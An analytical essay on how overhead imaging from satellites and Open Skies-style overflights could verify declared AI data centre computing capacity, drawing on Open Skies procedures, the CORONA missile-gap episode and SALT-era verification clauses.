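# Overhead imaging as a check on declared AI computing capacity: lessons from Open Skies and wartime photo-reconnaissance

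## What has to be checked, and what a picture from above can show

For decades, states have used overhead imaging, which is photography of the ground from aircraft or satellites, to check what other states report about their weapons. It could also be used to check what states or companies report about their AI computing capacity, meaning the stock of specialised chips on which they train and run AI models. These chips are housed in data centres. Large data centres use so much electricity and give off so much heat that a good part of their machinery has to be outdoors.

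Companies already voluntarily announce AI data centres of 100 megawatts (MW). In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, the largest builder of data centres in the Middle East and North Africa, announced one in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with a footprint of 100,000 square metres and 20 data halls of 5 MW each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the company's statements with satellite pictures of the site. Suppose an owner declared a 100 MW site like this one, and a verifier (the state, body or group that checks a declaration) had to check it using only such pictures, without a site visit, electricity bills or a list of chips.

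Calls for an internationally verified slowdown have made the case less hypothetical. In July 2026 employees of AI companies sent the US government a letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), asking it to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed coordination with authoritarian governments but warned that compliance would be hard to verify. On 9 November nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published. The declaration treats verification as urgent but does not oblige anyone to declare computing capacity, nor does any other agreement known by early December.

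The verifier has to check whether a declared site matches its description, how much computing capacity it has, and whether it is running and for what purpose. The verifier also has to check whether there are data centres that somebody should have declared but did not.

Overhead images are much more useful for some of these questions than for others. The description is the easiest to test because it concerns large objects in the open. For example, an owner might say that a data centre with 20 halls stands at a certain place and has its roof on.

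Capacity is harder to check, because images don't show electrical power directly. The verifier has to infer it from equipment that scales with power, mainly by counting and measuring cooling units, and specialists disagree about how much this can reveal. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists grants that no such image shows a chip, but still defends "broad data center capacity estimates". The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a broad estimate is enough to tell 100 MW from 300 MW but not from 110 MW.

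Whether the site is running, and for what, is even harder to tell from above. A finished data centre looks much the same from month to month, whether busy or idle. Cars in the car park show little more than that staff are probably there. Epoch AI, a research group, maintains a public database of large AI data centres. Its handbook to the database, *Methodology*, warns that even an analyst who understands every machine on a site may not know whose models run there, because AI companies rent capacity from firms such as Oracle and Amazon and often keep the terms secret.

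Even complete knowledge of the Ajman site would not show whether its owner has a second site two hundred kilometres away. To find out, the verifier has to search whole territories. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that pictures alone would find even a very large data centre without prior knowledge of its location, because the buildings can look too generic.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in a similar way. It asks whether declared uses of computing are what the owner says, whether known data centres have undeclared uses, and whether anyone has hidden data centres. Its wider system relies on security features in chips, monitoring devices and people inside the industry, with satellite images among the "less robust" supplements. That ranking fits its aim of learning what models, data and code ran on the chips. Checking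 a declaration of capacity requires less information. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, lists the number of chips, their energy consumption and their location among the things a verifier could track. Overhead images show the location and, in part, the energy supply, although the chips themselves are under a roof.

### The parts of an AI data centre, and why they show

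The main buildings are the data halls, which house the racks. A rack is a metal cabinet a little over two metres tall, with a base of about half a square metre. One standard rack from the chip maker Nvidia, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) and draws more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in data centres that do no AI work commonly draw about 10 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

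If the computing equipment at the declared site draws 100 MW, the site can run at most 1,000 such racks, or 72,000 GPUs. Pushed together, the racks would cover about 500 square metres, half a percent of the footprint that Khazna announced. Real halls need aisles, pipes and cables, so the true share is larger. But it would take ten times as many ordinary racks to use the same power, so floor area is a poor guide to capacity, and the machinery that supplies power and removes heat is a better one.

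Practically all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. At 10 kilowatts a rack, fans and air conditioners can deal with it. At 100 they cannot, and modern AI data centres use liquid instead. A coolant flows through metal plates on the chips, leaves the rack and passes its heat to water, and the water carries the heat out of the computer rooms. From there it has to get into the open air, and operators commonly choose between two kinds of equipment:

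- An evaporative cooling tower works together with a water-cooled chiller, which is in effect a very large refrigerator. The chiller moves the heat into a second loop of water, and the tower exposes that water to the air, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. From above, towers look like rectangular blocks with a few large round fans on top.
- An air-cooled chiller does without the second loop and sucks air directly over its refrigerant coils. It looks like a box or shipping container with many small fans in a grid. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each unit.

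Electrical equipment is also visible from above. A substation lowers the grid's voltage to what the site can use, and in the United States it usually looks like a grey slab with transformers, steel frames and cables on it. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along the halls and look like thin pale rectangles without fans. One data centre in Amazon and Anthropic's Project Rainier has plans for 238 of them. Some sites also burn natural gas in on-site turbines, which an analyst can recognise by their round exhaust stacks.

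Epoch AI treats the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation as the signature of an AI data centre. A warehouse can have the same huge pale roof as a data centre, but it has lorries and loading bays around its edges. A picture of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, taken on 19 October 2025, shows three substations, rows of generators, 12 gas turbines, cooling towers and air-cooled chillers.

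Some data centres don't show every part of this signature. Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips with no obvious fans outside, although Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as racks get hotter. In China, and in hot, dry countries such as the Emirates, the substation may be inside its own building. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors. A power plant may be far away, and a substation next door may serve somebody else. Finding all the parts around one large hall is strong evidence of a data centre, but a missing part is only weak evidence against one.

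### Units of power and computing

"100 MW" is ambiguous until the owner says what it measures. IT power is the electrical power available to the computing equipment. Facility power is IT power plus the power for cooling, power conversion and lighting. The ratio between the two capacities is the peak power usage effectiveness, or peak PUE:

$$\text{peak PUE} = \frac{\text{facility power capacity}}{\text{IT power capacity}}$$

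Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everybody else, unless it has better evidence about a site. At a PUE of 1.4, if the owner's 100 MW is IT power, the site needs a supply of 140 MW. If it is facility power, only about 71 MW reaches the computers. An honest owner and a careful verifier could therefore end up 40% apart if the owner doesn't specify which kind of power the figure refers to.

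Peak PUE tends to be somewhat higher than the ordinary PUE that companies more often publish, because the cooling has to cope with the hottest days of summer. Ordinary PUE divides the energy the whole facility used over a period such as a year by the energy its computers used. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. IT power and facility power, as defined here, measure a site's capacity to draw power, which may be well above what it is drawing on the day of the picture.

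Megawatts alone do not give computing capacity either, since newer chips do more arithmetic for the same power. To compare sites with different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit performance. An 8-bit number takes up eight binary digits, a coarse format in which, as far as Epoch AI can tell, companies do most of the arithmetic in their largest training runs. The conversion is a division:

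$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second}}{1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

The denominator is half the figure on Nvidia's H100 data sheet. The data sheet figure is for calculations that use a shortcut called sparsity, in which the chip skips some of the numbers, and most large training runs do not use it. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second without the shortcut counts as about two H100e.

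H100e measures a rate, whereas training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Proposed agreements often target this total, or something close to it. For example, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a coalition led by the United States and China to restrict the scale of AI training.

Epoch AI puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, on hardware equivalent to about 100,000 H100s (100,000 H100e). At full theoretical speed, those chips perform 1.979 × 10²⁰ operations per second and would finish in 29 days. Real runs fall well short of theoretical speed, so the training must have taken longer, and how much longer depends on what happens inside the building. A developer can also spread one run over several data centres, which is called distributed training. A verifier who knew a site's H100e exactly could therefore work out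 the most training compute it could have delivered in a year, but could not tell from that figure alone how much went into any one model.

### Resolution, revisit and the kinds of picture

Ground resolution is the size of the smallest ground detail that an image records. Suppliers often give it as the width of ground that one pixel covers, which slightly overstates what the image can show, because an object must cover several pixels before anyone can identify it. The table applies three common resolutions to a site with Ajman's footprint and to the 5.5-metre-wide fans on a cooling tower at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska.

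| Ground resolution | Pixels over 100,000 m² | Pixels across a 5.5 m fan | What an analyst can make out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1,000 | about half of one | Cleared ground, the outline of a site, large buildings |
| 50 cm | 400,000 | 11 | Halls, substations, rows of generators, cooling towers and their fans |
| 30 cm | 1.1 million | 18 | Finer detail on cooling equipment, including the small fans on chillers |

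Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission, provides free pictures at 10-metre resolution. One from 14 October 2024 shows the perimeter of the Ajman site and a dark line inside it. That was enough to confirm that somebody had broken ground, as Khazna announced the next day. The line could be identified only in a sharper picture from 16 November, which showed the beginning of a paved road.

Improving resolution from 50 to 30 centimetres matters a good deal for estimating capacity from chiller fans. A fan one metre across would span two pixels at 50 centimetres and about three at 30, which is barely enough to count fans. Epoch AI asks for 30 centimetres or finer when it counts them, while the Federation of American Scientists says that small fans generally become distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 centimetres.

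The verifier needs sharp images from a supplier, and needs them often. The revisit interval is the time between two usable images of the same place, which can be much longer than the time between satellite passes because some passes show only cloud. The eight images in the Federation's study of Ajman, which its analyst picked from public archives, have gaps of 13 days to more than five months between them. An event that happens between two images can be dated only to that gap. This is tolerable for a building that takes two years to finish, but much less so for equipment that a lorry can deliver within a week.

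Most of these pictures are optical, meaning they record reflected sunlight, and they look like photographs. Analysts interpret them by size, shape, shadow, pattern and change, which is called photo-interpretation. Optical sensors don't work at night or through cloud or smoke. Aircraft can fly lower and take more detailed pictures, but they need permission to enter a country's airspace, which members of the Open Skies Treaty granted one another.

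Radar satellites send out their own radio pulses and record the echoes, so they work in the dark and through cloud. But their images look little like photographs and take more training to read. The Federation of American Scientists still lists the use of radar on data centres as a subject for future research.

Thermal images record the heat that surfaces give off, so they are most useful for telling whether a site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to help determine when a data centre started up. Thermal images from satellites are much coarser. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on 30 March 2026, resolves 3.5 metres at best, which is unusually fine for a thermal satellite. One of the Omaha fans would cover about a pixel and a half. A verifier might see a warm strip where a bank of cooling towers is running, but would need an optical image to count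 the fans.

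## Overflights by agreement: the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over the whole of one another's territory and requires them to accept such flights over their own. It dates from 1992 and is still in force, although the United States and Russia have both left. Its purpose is to build confidence, on the theory that states are less likely to misread each other's armies if they can look at them. It does not limit weapons or require members to declare forces for the cameras to check. Its procedures are the interesting part for a verifier of AI computing capacity, because rival states had to agree on who may take pictures, how sharp the pictures may be, how much warning the other side gets and who keeps the film.

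In July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. Moscow refused, claiming that the flights would be used for extensive spying, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*. President George H. W. Bush revived the proposal in May 1989, and NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact began negotiations in February 1990. Ministers signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, but it did not enter into force until 1 January 2002 because it needed 20 ratifications, including those of every large member. In the meantime, the signatories practised with joint trial flights. The United States alone took part in 77, according to the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Flights Begin*.

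### One flight, step by step

The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) gives each member a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may carry out. The active quota cannot exceed the passive one, and no state may use more than half of another's passive quota. The United States had a passive quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus, which counted as one member. Germany, France and Britain had 12 each, and Portugal had two. The first distribution of flights was well below these ceilings, with eight American flights a year over Russia and Belarus and four in the other direction.

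The observing state must give at least 72 hours' notice of its arrival. The notice lists the people, the aircraft, the airfield and the approximate distance, but not the route. The host has 24 hours to acknowledge the notice and say whether it will insist on supplying its own aircraft.

The observers hand over a mission plan, with the route and flying height, only after they arrive. The host then has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. It can base changes on the weather, the state of the airfields or a conflict with the treaty's planning rules, but no change may put any point of its territory out of view. If the two sides still disagree eight hours after the plan is submitted, the observers can decline to fly, and the flight does not count against anyone's quota. Otherwise the flight starts at least 24 hours after the host receives the plan and must end within 96 hours of the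 observers' arrival. With the minimum notice, the flight therefore starts between four and seven days after the first message, and the host knows the route for at least the last day.

Before take-off, the host's inspectors examine the aircraft and its sensors. Covers that open only from the outside block the lenses while the aircraft flies into and out of the country. The host lays out a calibration target near the airfield, and either side can ask the crew to fly over it to confirm how much detail the cameras record. Two flight monitors and an interpreter from the host country travel on board, normally with one more monitor at each sensor's control station. The aircraft flies straight from one agreed point to the next. It may not circle over a place or cross its own path unless the host agrees.

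The rules for the film are stricter still. The crew may not transmit any data during the flight. Both sides watch the film being sealed in containers. When one state develops it, up to two officials from the other may observe each step. If the observers brought the aircraft and shot two original negatives, the host chooses which one to keep, so neither side gains anything by spoiling one. If there is only one negative, the host receives a duplicate as soon as the laboratory has made it. Every other member gets a mission report within seven days of the observers' departure and can buy copies of the pictures.

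In July 2025 a Portuguese-led team flew a Romanian Antonov An-30 over Bosnia and Herzegovina, with Spanish, Romanian and Benelux members aboard. The Spanish Defence Staff's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an 'Open Skies' Observation Flight* (2025) reports that Bosnian officials first inspected the aircraft and its digital camera in Sarajevo. The crew then flew 711.5 kilometres in one leg and took 600 pictures, mainly of military installations. Technicians processed the pictures in Sarajevo, and every participating country received a copy.

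#### The limits on the sensors

The treaty allows four kinds of sensor and limits how much detail each may capture. Still and video cameras may record detail down to 30 centimetres, and infrared scanners, which make thermal images, down to 50 centimetres. The limit for radar is three metres by one method of measurement, which is equivalent to distinguishing two reflectors five metres apart. Cameras record finer detail the lower they fly, so the members enforce the limit by setting a minimum height above the ground for each camera, which the mission plan has to meet.

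The articles set these figures without explaining them, but the Arms Control Association's account of the treaty's purpose makes the logic fairly clear. The pictures have to be good enough to identify artillery, fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles, but more detail than that mostly serves spying, which was Moscow's objection in 1955. With a cap, a host knows in advance how much any flight can reveal. Together with a rule that every sensor must be commercially available to all members, the cap also stops the richest members from getting much better pictures than the rest. When Russia asked in 2016 to fit one of its aircraft with digital sensors, some critics argued that it would gain an advantage over the other members, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

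### What the flights achieved

Russia made the first official flights in August 2002, over Britain and Germany. A Benelux team made the five hundredth on 20 August 2008, over Bosnia and Herzegovina, according to the OSCE's *500th flight marks milestone in Open Skies treaty* (2008). The OSCE, or Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, hosts the treaty's meetings in Vienna. By 2019 the members had made more than 1,500 flights.

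That total shows that rivals can keep up a demanding routine for years, including years of open hostility, but not how much anyone learned. Since the treaty sets no limits on forces, there is no count of violations caught by the cameras. The flights over Ukraine are the best evidence that members valued them in a crisis. In 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, American aircraft flew three times over Crimea and eastern Ukraine, and the same crews kept flying over Russia, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. After Russian forces attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait on 25 November 2018, the United States responded with an "extraordinary" flight, meaning one outside the yearly quotas. Representatives of Canada, Germany, France, Romania and Britain joined it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Conducts "Extraordinary" Open Skies Flight Over Ukraine*. The Americans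 presented it as a demonstration of support for Ukraine. The flight was at least as much a political signal, which an unannounced satellite pass could not have sent, as a way to gather information.

### Disputes and departures

Two disputes over small pieces of territory caused most of the damage to the Open Skies Treaty. Davis traces both in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

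One dispute concerned the border between Russia and Georgia. The treaty keeps aircraft at least ten kilometres from the border of any non-member state. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised two breakaway Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states, and from 2010 it applied the ten-kilometre rule to their borders. The United States and other members rejected this because they regarded both regions as part of Georgia, which is a member. Georgia banned Russian flights in 2012. BITS (2018), a research group in Berlin, explains that Georgia then refused to support any distribution of quotas that included a Russian flight over its territory. The members decide by consensus, so there were no regular quota flights in 2018.

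The other dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometres, saying a Polish flight that year had endangered civil aircraft. Other members replied that the treaty did not allow such a limit. In 2017 the United States retaliated by restricting the length of Russian flights over Hawaii and ending overnight stays at two air bases. Russia then reduced the number of airfields open to American aircraft. In 2019 Russia refused a joint Canadian and American flight over a military exercise, again citing safety.

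It is debatable how serious all this was. The US State Department's public reports raised serious concerns about Russia from 2005 on but did not formally find it "in violation" until 2018, and Davis notes that even those reports acknowledge that the rules are ambiguous. In February 2020 Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. Three months later the Trump administration nevertheless announced that the United States would leave the treaty because Russia was not complying. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. Ten NATO members and two partner countries shared the concerns about Russia but regretted the decision and said they would carry on with the treaty.

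Russia's reasons concerned the images from the flights. Every member can obtain copies, and most of the remaining members were American allies. According to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, a chapter in the following year's yearbook, Moscow demanded a legally binding promise that the remaining members would not pass data to Washington or bar Russian flights over American bases in Europe. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum on 30 December 2020 but were willing to keep discussing the matter. Russia announced its own departure two weeks later and left on 18 December 2021.

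President Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal as a candidate, but he did not reverse it in office. His State Department thought that rejoining while Russia was still violating the treaty would send the wrong message. Rejoining would also have required a two-thirds majority in the Senate or a legally doubtful way around it, whereas leaving had required only six months' written notice. This difference matters to anyone designing a similar agreement, because a withdrawal made in anger may be hard for the next government to reverse.

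The treaty continues with 32 members, still including Belarus, according to the OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission*. They held their fifth review conference in Vienna in October 2025 (Karimkhanov, *Bosnia chairs 5th Review Conference in Vienna*, 2025). But almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and NATO members do not fly over each other, so far fewer places are left to observe. Three aircraft were in use in mid-2025, one each from Romania, Germany and Turkey, and the Turkish one still used film. Bosnia and Herzegovina's defence ministry scheduled another flight over the country for 15 to 19 June 2026, according to FENA's *Bosnia and Herzegovina to host international Open Skies observation flight* (2026).

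### Whether satellites made the treaty redundant

Long before the Americans left, critics had argued that the treaty was a museum piece, since military and even commercial satellites could take pictures as good as its cameras or better. Davis sets out the reply. Satellites follow fixed orbits and cannot see through cloud with an ordinary camera, and most members had little or no access to them. For a small or medium-sized European state, the flights were an independent source of information about its neighbours. (Cloud blocks an aircraft's optical camera too, but the crew can wait a day or change course.)

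Alexander Graef and Moritz Kütt, two researchers in Hamburg quoted in The Moscow Times (2021), also pointed out that representatives of the observing and observed states sit in the same aircraft during a flight. Satellites and purchased photographs offer no comparable contact between the two states.

The argument about access is much weaker now that commercial suppliers sell sharp pictures to customers without satellites of their own, but the argument about sharing still holds. A government that accuses another on the basis of its own satellite pictures has to persuade everybody else that they are genuine, and it may not want to show them at full sharpness. After an Open Skies flight, both sides have copies of the same pictures, taken at an agreed time and place by a camera that both have inspected. They can still disagree about what a picture shows, but they can hardly dispute that it is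 real. This would be very useful in a dispute over a declared data centre, particularly to states that have no image analysts of their own and would otherwise have to rely on American or Chinese claims.

Russia's exit shows a weakness of this arrangement. Because the treaty gave every member a right to the pictures, it could not keep them from a former member that was friendly with many of those remaining. The risk seems smaller for pictures of data centres, since anyone can buy a picture of the outside and the roof hides the chips. But an aircraft flying from one data centre to the next also photographs whatever lies between them, unless the crew turns the cameras off.

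### The rules applied to data centres

Researchers on AI verification have mostly looked to satellites. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including remote sensing from satellites and aircraft. It classes remote sensing as a national technical means, which a state can use without the other side's consent. It also suggests that commitments like those in START, the American and Russian treaty on nuclear weapons, could make remote sensing work better by ruling out interference and arranging exchanges of data. Overflights by agreement need consent, and the paper does not list them as a separate method. The proposals for new uses of Open Skies that Graef reviews concern the Arctic, environmental monitoring and disaster relief. Neither work recommends applying the treaty's rules to data centres, though the treaty's numbers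 are easy to apply to them.

The existing treaty could not be used to check declared computing capacity at Abilene or Ajman, because its members have no right to fly over either place. The United States has left the treaty, and neither China nor the United Arab Emirates ever joined. A new agreement would have to include those governments, though not necessarily the companies that own the buildings, because states control access to their airspace.

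#### Resolution

Analysts can estimate a site's power by counting the small fans on its air-cooled chillers. At the treaty's resolution limit of 30 centimetres, they could just about count these fans but could not measure them well. The treaty defines resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects appear separate. This is a stricter test than pixel width, so a treaty picture should be at least as sharp as a satellite picture with 30-centimetre pixels, but not much sharper.

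An agreement for data centres could set a different resolution limit. At ten centimetres, a one-metre fan would be ten times as wide as the finest visible detail. The owner would reveal little more, since the sharper images would still show only the roof. The host country's armed forces would probably object more, because the camera would also photograph everything else along the route. The agreement could address this by allowing the sharper camera to run only over declared sites. Open Skies mission reports already record when and where each sensor was on.

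The treaty's infrared limit of fifty centimetres is seven times finer than the best resolution of the thermal satellite HotSat-2. A scanner at that limit could show which individual cooling towers were giving off heat, and so help to tell whether a site is running. The treaty's members offer no experience with such scanners, because they were using only still and video cameras when Graef wrote about the events of 2021. The treaty allowed radar from the beginning, but until the end of 2005 it barred infrared scanners unless both sides agreed to their use. Radar at the treaty's limit would show halls through cloud, but not fans.

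#### Notice

The Congressional Research Service (2016), which advises the US Congress, points out that 72 hours' notice gives a host time to suspend sensitive military exercises or activities. The notice hardly matters for a building, because nobody can take down a hall or a substation in a week and put it back afterwards. If a data centre takes two years to build, the four to seven days between the notice and the flight are at most one percent of that time.

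Agreed flights can check equipment well but activity badly, unless the agreement cuts the warning to a few hours. Operators can pause computing work much faster than an army can hide a tank regiment, and the day's warning that comes with the route would give them plenty of time. A thermal picture taken after such warning shows what the owner was willing to let the observers see. An owner that stopped all work for two days around each of four visits a year would lose eight days, or about two percent of the site's annual computing time, and may accept that loss to hide its activity.

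#### Refusals

States usually cited flight safety when they objected to a route, as Russia did both over Kaliningrad and for the military exercise in 2019. A host could use the same excuse for a data centre close to a busy airport. A single refusal would matter less there, because a data centre will still be there next month, while an exercise ends in days or weeks and one refusal can hide it for good. A state that kept finding reasons to keep aircraft away from the same building would also draw the other states' attention to it.

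The veto that Georgia used is harder to accept. One member stopped regular flights for a year over a grievance that did not involve most of the others, and a year would be long enough for an owner to add a great deal of cooling equipment. A better rule might let the previous year's quotas continue automatically for every pair of states that is not in dispute.

#### Quotas

How many sites could the flights cover? Take a country with the old American quota of 42 flights a year and the treaty's limit of 4,900 kilometres for a flight from Washington's Dulles airport. Suppose that each data centre campus on the route adds 250 kilometres, including its share of the way out and back. That spacing is an assumption, and real campuses cluster in some regions and are far apart in others. One flight then passes

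$$\frac{4{,}900\ \text{km}}{250\ \text{km}} \approx 19\ \text{campuses}$$

The table below gives the yearly totals if the verifier wants a picture of every campus each quarter, which is slow but tolerable for monitoring construction. The last row uses the twelve flights that the United States made over Russia in 2009, according to the Arms Control Association.

| Flights in a year | Visits to campuses | Campuses seen four times a year |
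|---|---|---|
| 42 (the whole quota, all observing states together) | 798 | 199 |
| 21 (the most that any one state may fly) | 399 | 99 |
| 12 (American flights over Russia in 2009) | 228 | 57 |

If each campus adds 500 kilometres instead, a flight passes only nine, and a state with 21 flights can follow 47 campuses. Either way, a state with a quota on the Open Skies scale could monitor dozens of large declared sites, even though diplomats wrote the treaty's rules with tanks in mind. Observing states could cover many more sites if they divided the work and shared their pictures. This coverage would use every flight, leaving none for unexpected events. A verifier who wanted monthly pictures could cover only a third as many sites.

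Searching for undeclared sites is much harder, because the aircraft must also cover the land between the campuses. The treaty lets the cameras cover up to 50 kilometres on each side of the flight path, but the picture gets coarser towards the edges. If the sharp part of the strip were ten kilometres wide, a 4,900-kilometre flight would cover 49,000 square kilometres. With no overlap and no cloud, all 42 flights would cover about 2.1 million square kilometres, roughly a fifth of the area of the United States. A single country with half the flights would cover about a tenth.

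## Satellites: treaty rules, commercial imagery and control of access

On 18 August 1960 the United States launched a satellite that photographed about 4.3 million square kilometres of the Soviet Union, and it recovered the film the next day. That is twice the area that 42 Open Skies flights could photograph sharply in a year. The satellite was part of CORONA, a secret programme whose first twelve missions had failed. According to the National Reconnaissance Office's *CORONA*, the earliest pictures had a resolution of 40 feet (12 metres), about as coarse as today's free Sentinel-2 images. Later cameras resolved about two metres or slightly less. The last of CORONA's 145 missions was launched on 25 May 1972. The next day the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that relied on satellites to check compliance.

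### The missile gap

CORONA's first big test was a dispute over how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union had. Soviet engineers had tested one in August 1957, and in February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing them. Many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead, and its supposed lead became known as the "missile gap".

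US intelligence agencies had little evidence either way. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, completed in August 1960, they wrote that they could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the known test range and had no direct evidence of the production rate. They therefore reasoned from Soviet strategy and normal Soviet production practice, and produced three very different forecasts. Bird and Bird point out in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study that the CIA released, that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from them.

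The table compares those forecasts with the estimate of September 1961. The 1961 figures in the first three rows are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Launchers by mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
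| September 1961, majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |

The agencies took a year to lower their estimate this far. In June 1961 it was still 50 to 100 launchers. In a memorandum of early September, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, officials wrote that this figure was probably too high. By then CORONA had photographed many of the suspected launch areas, and analysts had found either no missile site there or one in an early state of construction. They had also learned what to look for, because launch sites in the field closely resembled the installations at the test ranges. A spy, the Soviet colonel Oleg Penkovskiy, also helped by reporting in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few operational missiles.

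As Bird and Bird put it, the agencies had to prove a negative, and only pictures of every possible launch area could do that. The U.S. intelligence community's September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, claims good coverage of only a little more than half of the most likely areas. The analysts allowed for the rest by including a few undiscovered complexes in their upper figure of 25. This was prudent, because two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places they had not suspected before.

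The Air Force had the same evidence but still believed there were about 50 launchers. Even so, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates had narrowed from 150 launchers to 40. In the end, the Soviet Union deployed its first type of ICBM at only one operational location.

Khrushchev had overstated his forces. Imaging can expose that kind of lie quite easily if the declaration has to give locations. An owner who declares 300 MW at a site with cooling equipment for 100 MW has to explain the difference. Understatement is much harder to expose, because the undeclared capacity could be anywhere in the country.

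### The clauses of 1972

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against ballistic missiles. The *Interim Agreement* (1972) froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Both came out of SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, and their verification clauses are nearly identical.

Under the 1972 ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union would each check the other using "national technical means of verification", meaning a state's own remote monitoring systems, chiefly satellites. Neither side could interfere with the other's systems or use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification", but neither had to change its "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". Garwin and Sagdeev credit the treaty with setting the precedent of accepting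 such monitoring and banning interference with it. This was a considerable change for the Soviet Union, which had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960.

The ban on interference would be the simplest of these clauses to apply to AI data centres. It would, for example, bar a state from dazzling a satellite's camera with a laser or jamming its radar as the satellite passed over a declared site. However, the 1972 wording protects only the other party's own means of verification. It is unclear whether that includes a private company's satellite when the other party only buys the pictures, so a new agreement should name commercial satellites explicitly.

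The ban on deliberate concealment is harder to apply. SALT II, which the two sides signed later, in 1979, defines such concealment as measures that a party takes deliberately to hinder or impede verification. A complaint therefore depends on the builder's intentions, which an image can't show. The roof of a data hall hides the chips completely, but it is there to keep out the weather, so it would hardly count as deliberate concealment. A net over the cooling equipment probably would. A solid screen around noisy chillers could be meant to reduce the noise or to hide the equipment.

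Owners would benefit most from the exemption for current construction practices. They could keep using existing designs with indoor chillers or substations, or without obvious fans outside. An owner who moved cooling equipment indoors for the first time after signing would have a weaker claim to the exemption, but the verifier could prove the change only if both sides had recorded normal practice at the start.

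#### Shelters and a net

A State Department report in the record of a 1979 U.S. Senate hearing describes a very similar argument between the superpowers over missile silos. American crews had long put small shelters over Minuteman ICBM silos while working on them. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 250 square metres, roughly four times the size of the largest earlier ones. Between four and twelve silos had such a shelter at any given time, each for ten days to four weeks.

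Moscow called this deliberate concealment. Washington replied that the shelters were there only because of the weather, but in 1977 it decided to make them almost 50% smaller. Moscow still objected, and in May 1979 the Americans stopped using them. SALT II (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists), which never entered into force, then banned shelters over ICBM silos if they impeded verification. This rule is much easier to apply than the general clause because nobody has to prove what a shelter is for.

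The Americans also complained in early 1977, when they saw a large net over a Soviet test silo under conversion. The Soviets denied that the Interim Agreement applied to the work but later removed the net. So the general clause had some effect, even when the two sides disagreed about what it covered. A specific rule for data centres might require that cooling equipment in the open on the day of signature stay uncovered.

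### Why the treaties counted silos

The Interim Agreement limited launchers, although people feared the missiles and their warheads. A missile can be hidden in any large shed, but a silo takes many months to build and cannot move, so a satellite that misses it on one pass can find it on another. When the parties signed, the United States had 1,054 land-based ICBM launchers and the Soviet Union an estimated 1,618, including those under construction. Neither was allowed to start building more. The American negotiators also wanted to ban mobile launchers because they were hard to verify, but the Soviet side refused, and the agreement does not cover them.

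To limit missile size, the negotiators similarly agreed that neither side would enlarge its silos by more than 10 to 15%, which analysts could check by measuring them. SALT II applied the idea to aircraft by requiring any that were exempt from a limit on their type to have "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible differences that showed whether they could perform the restricted mission.

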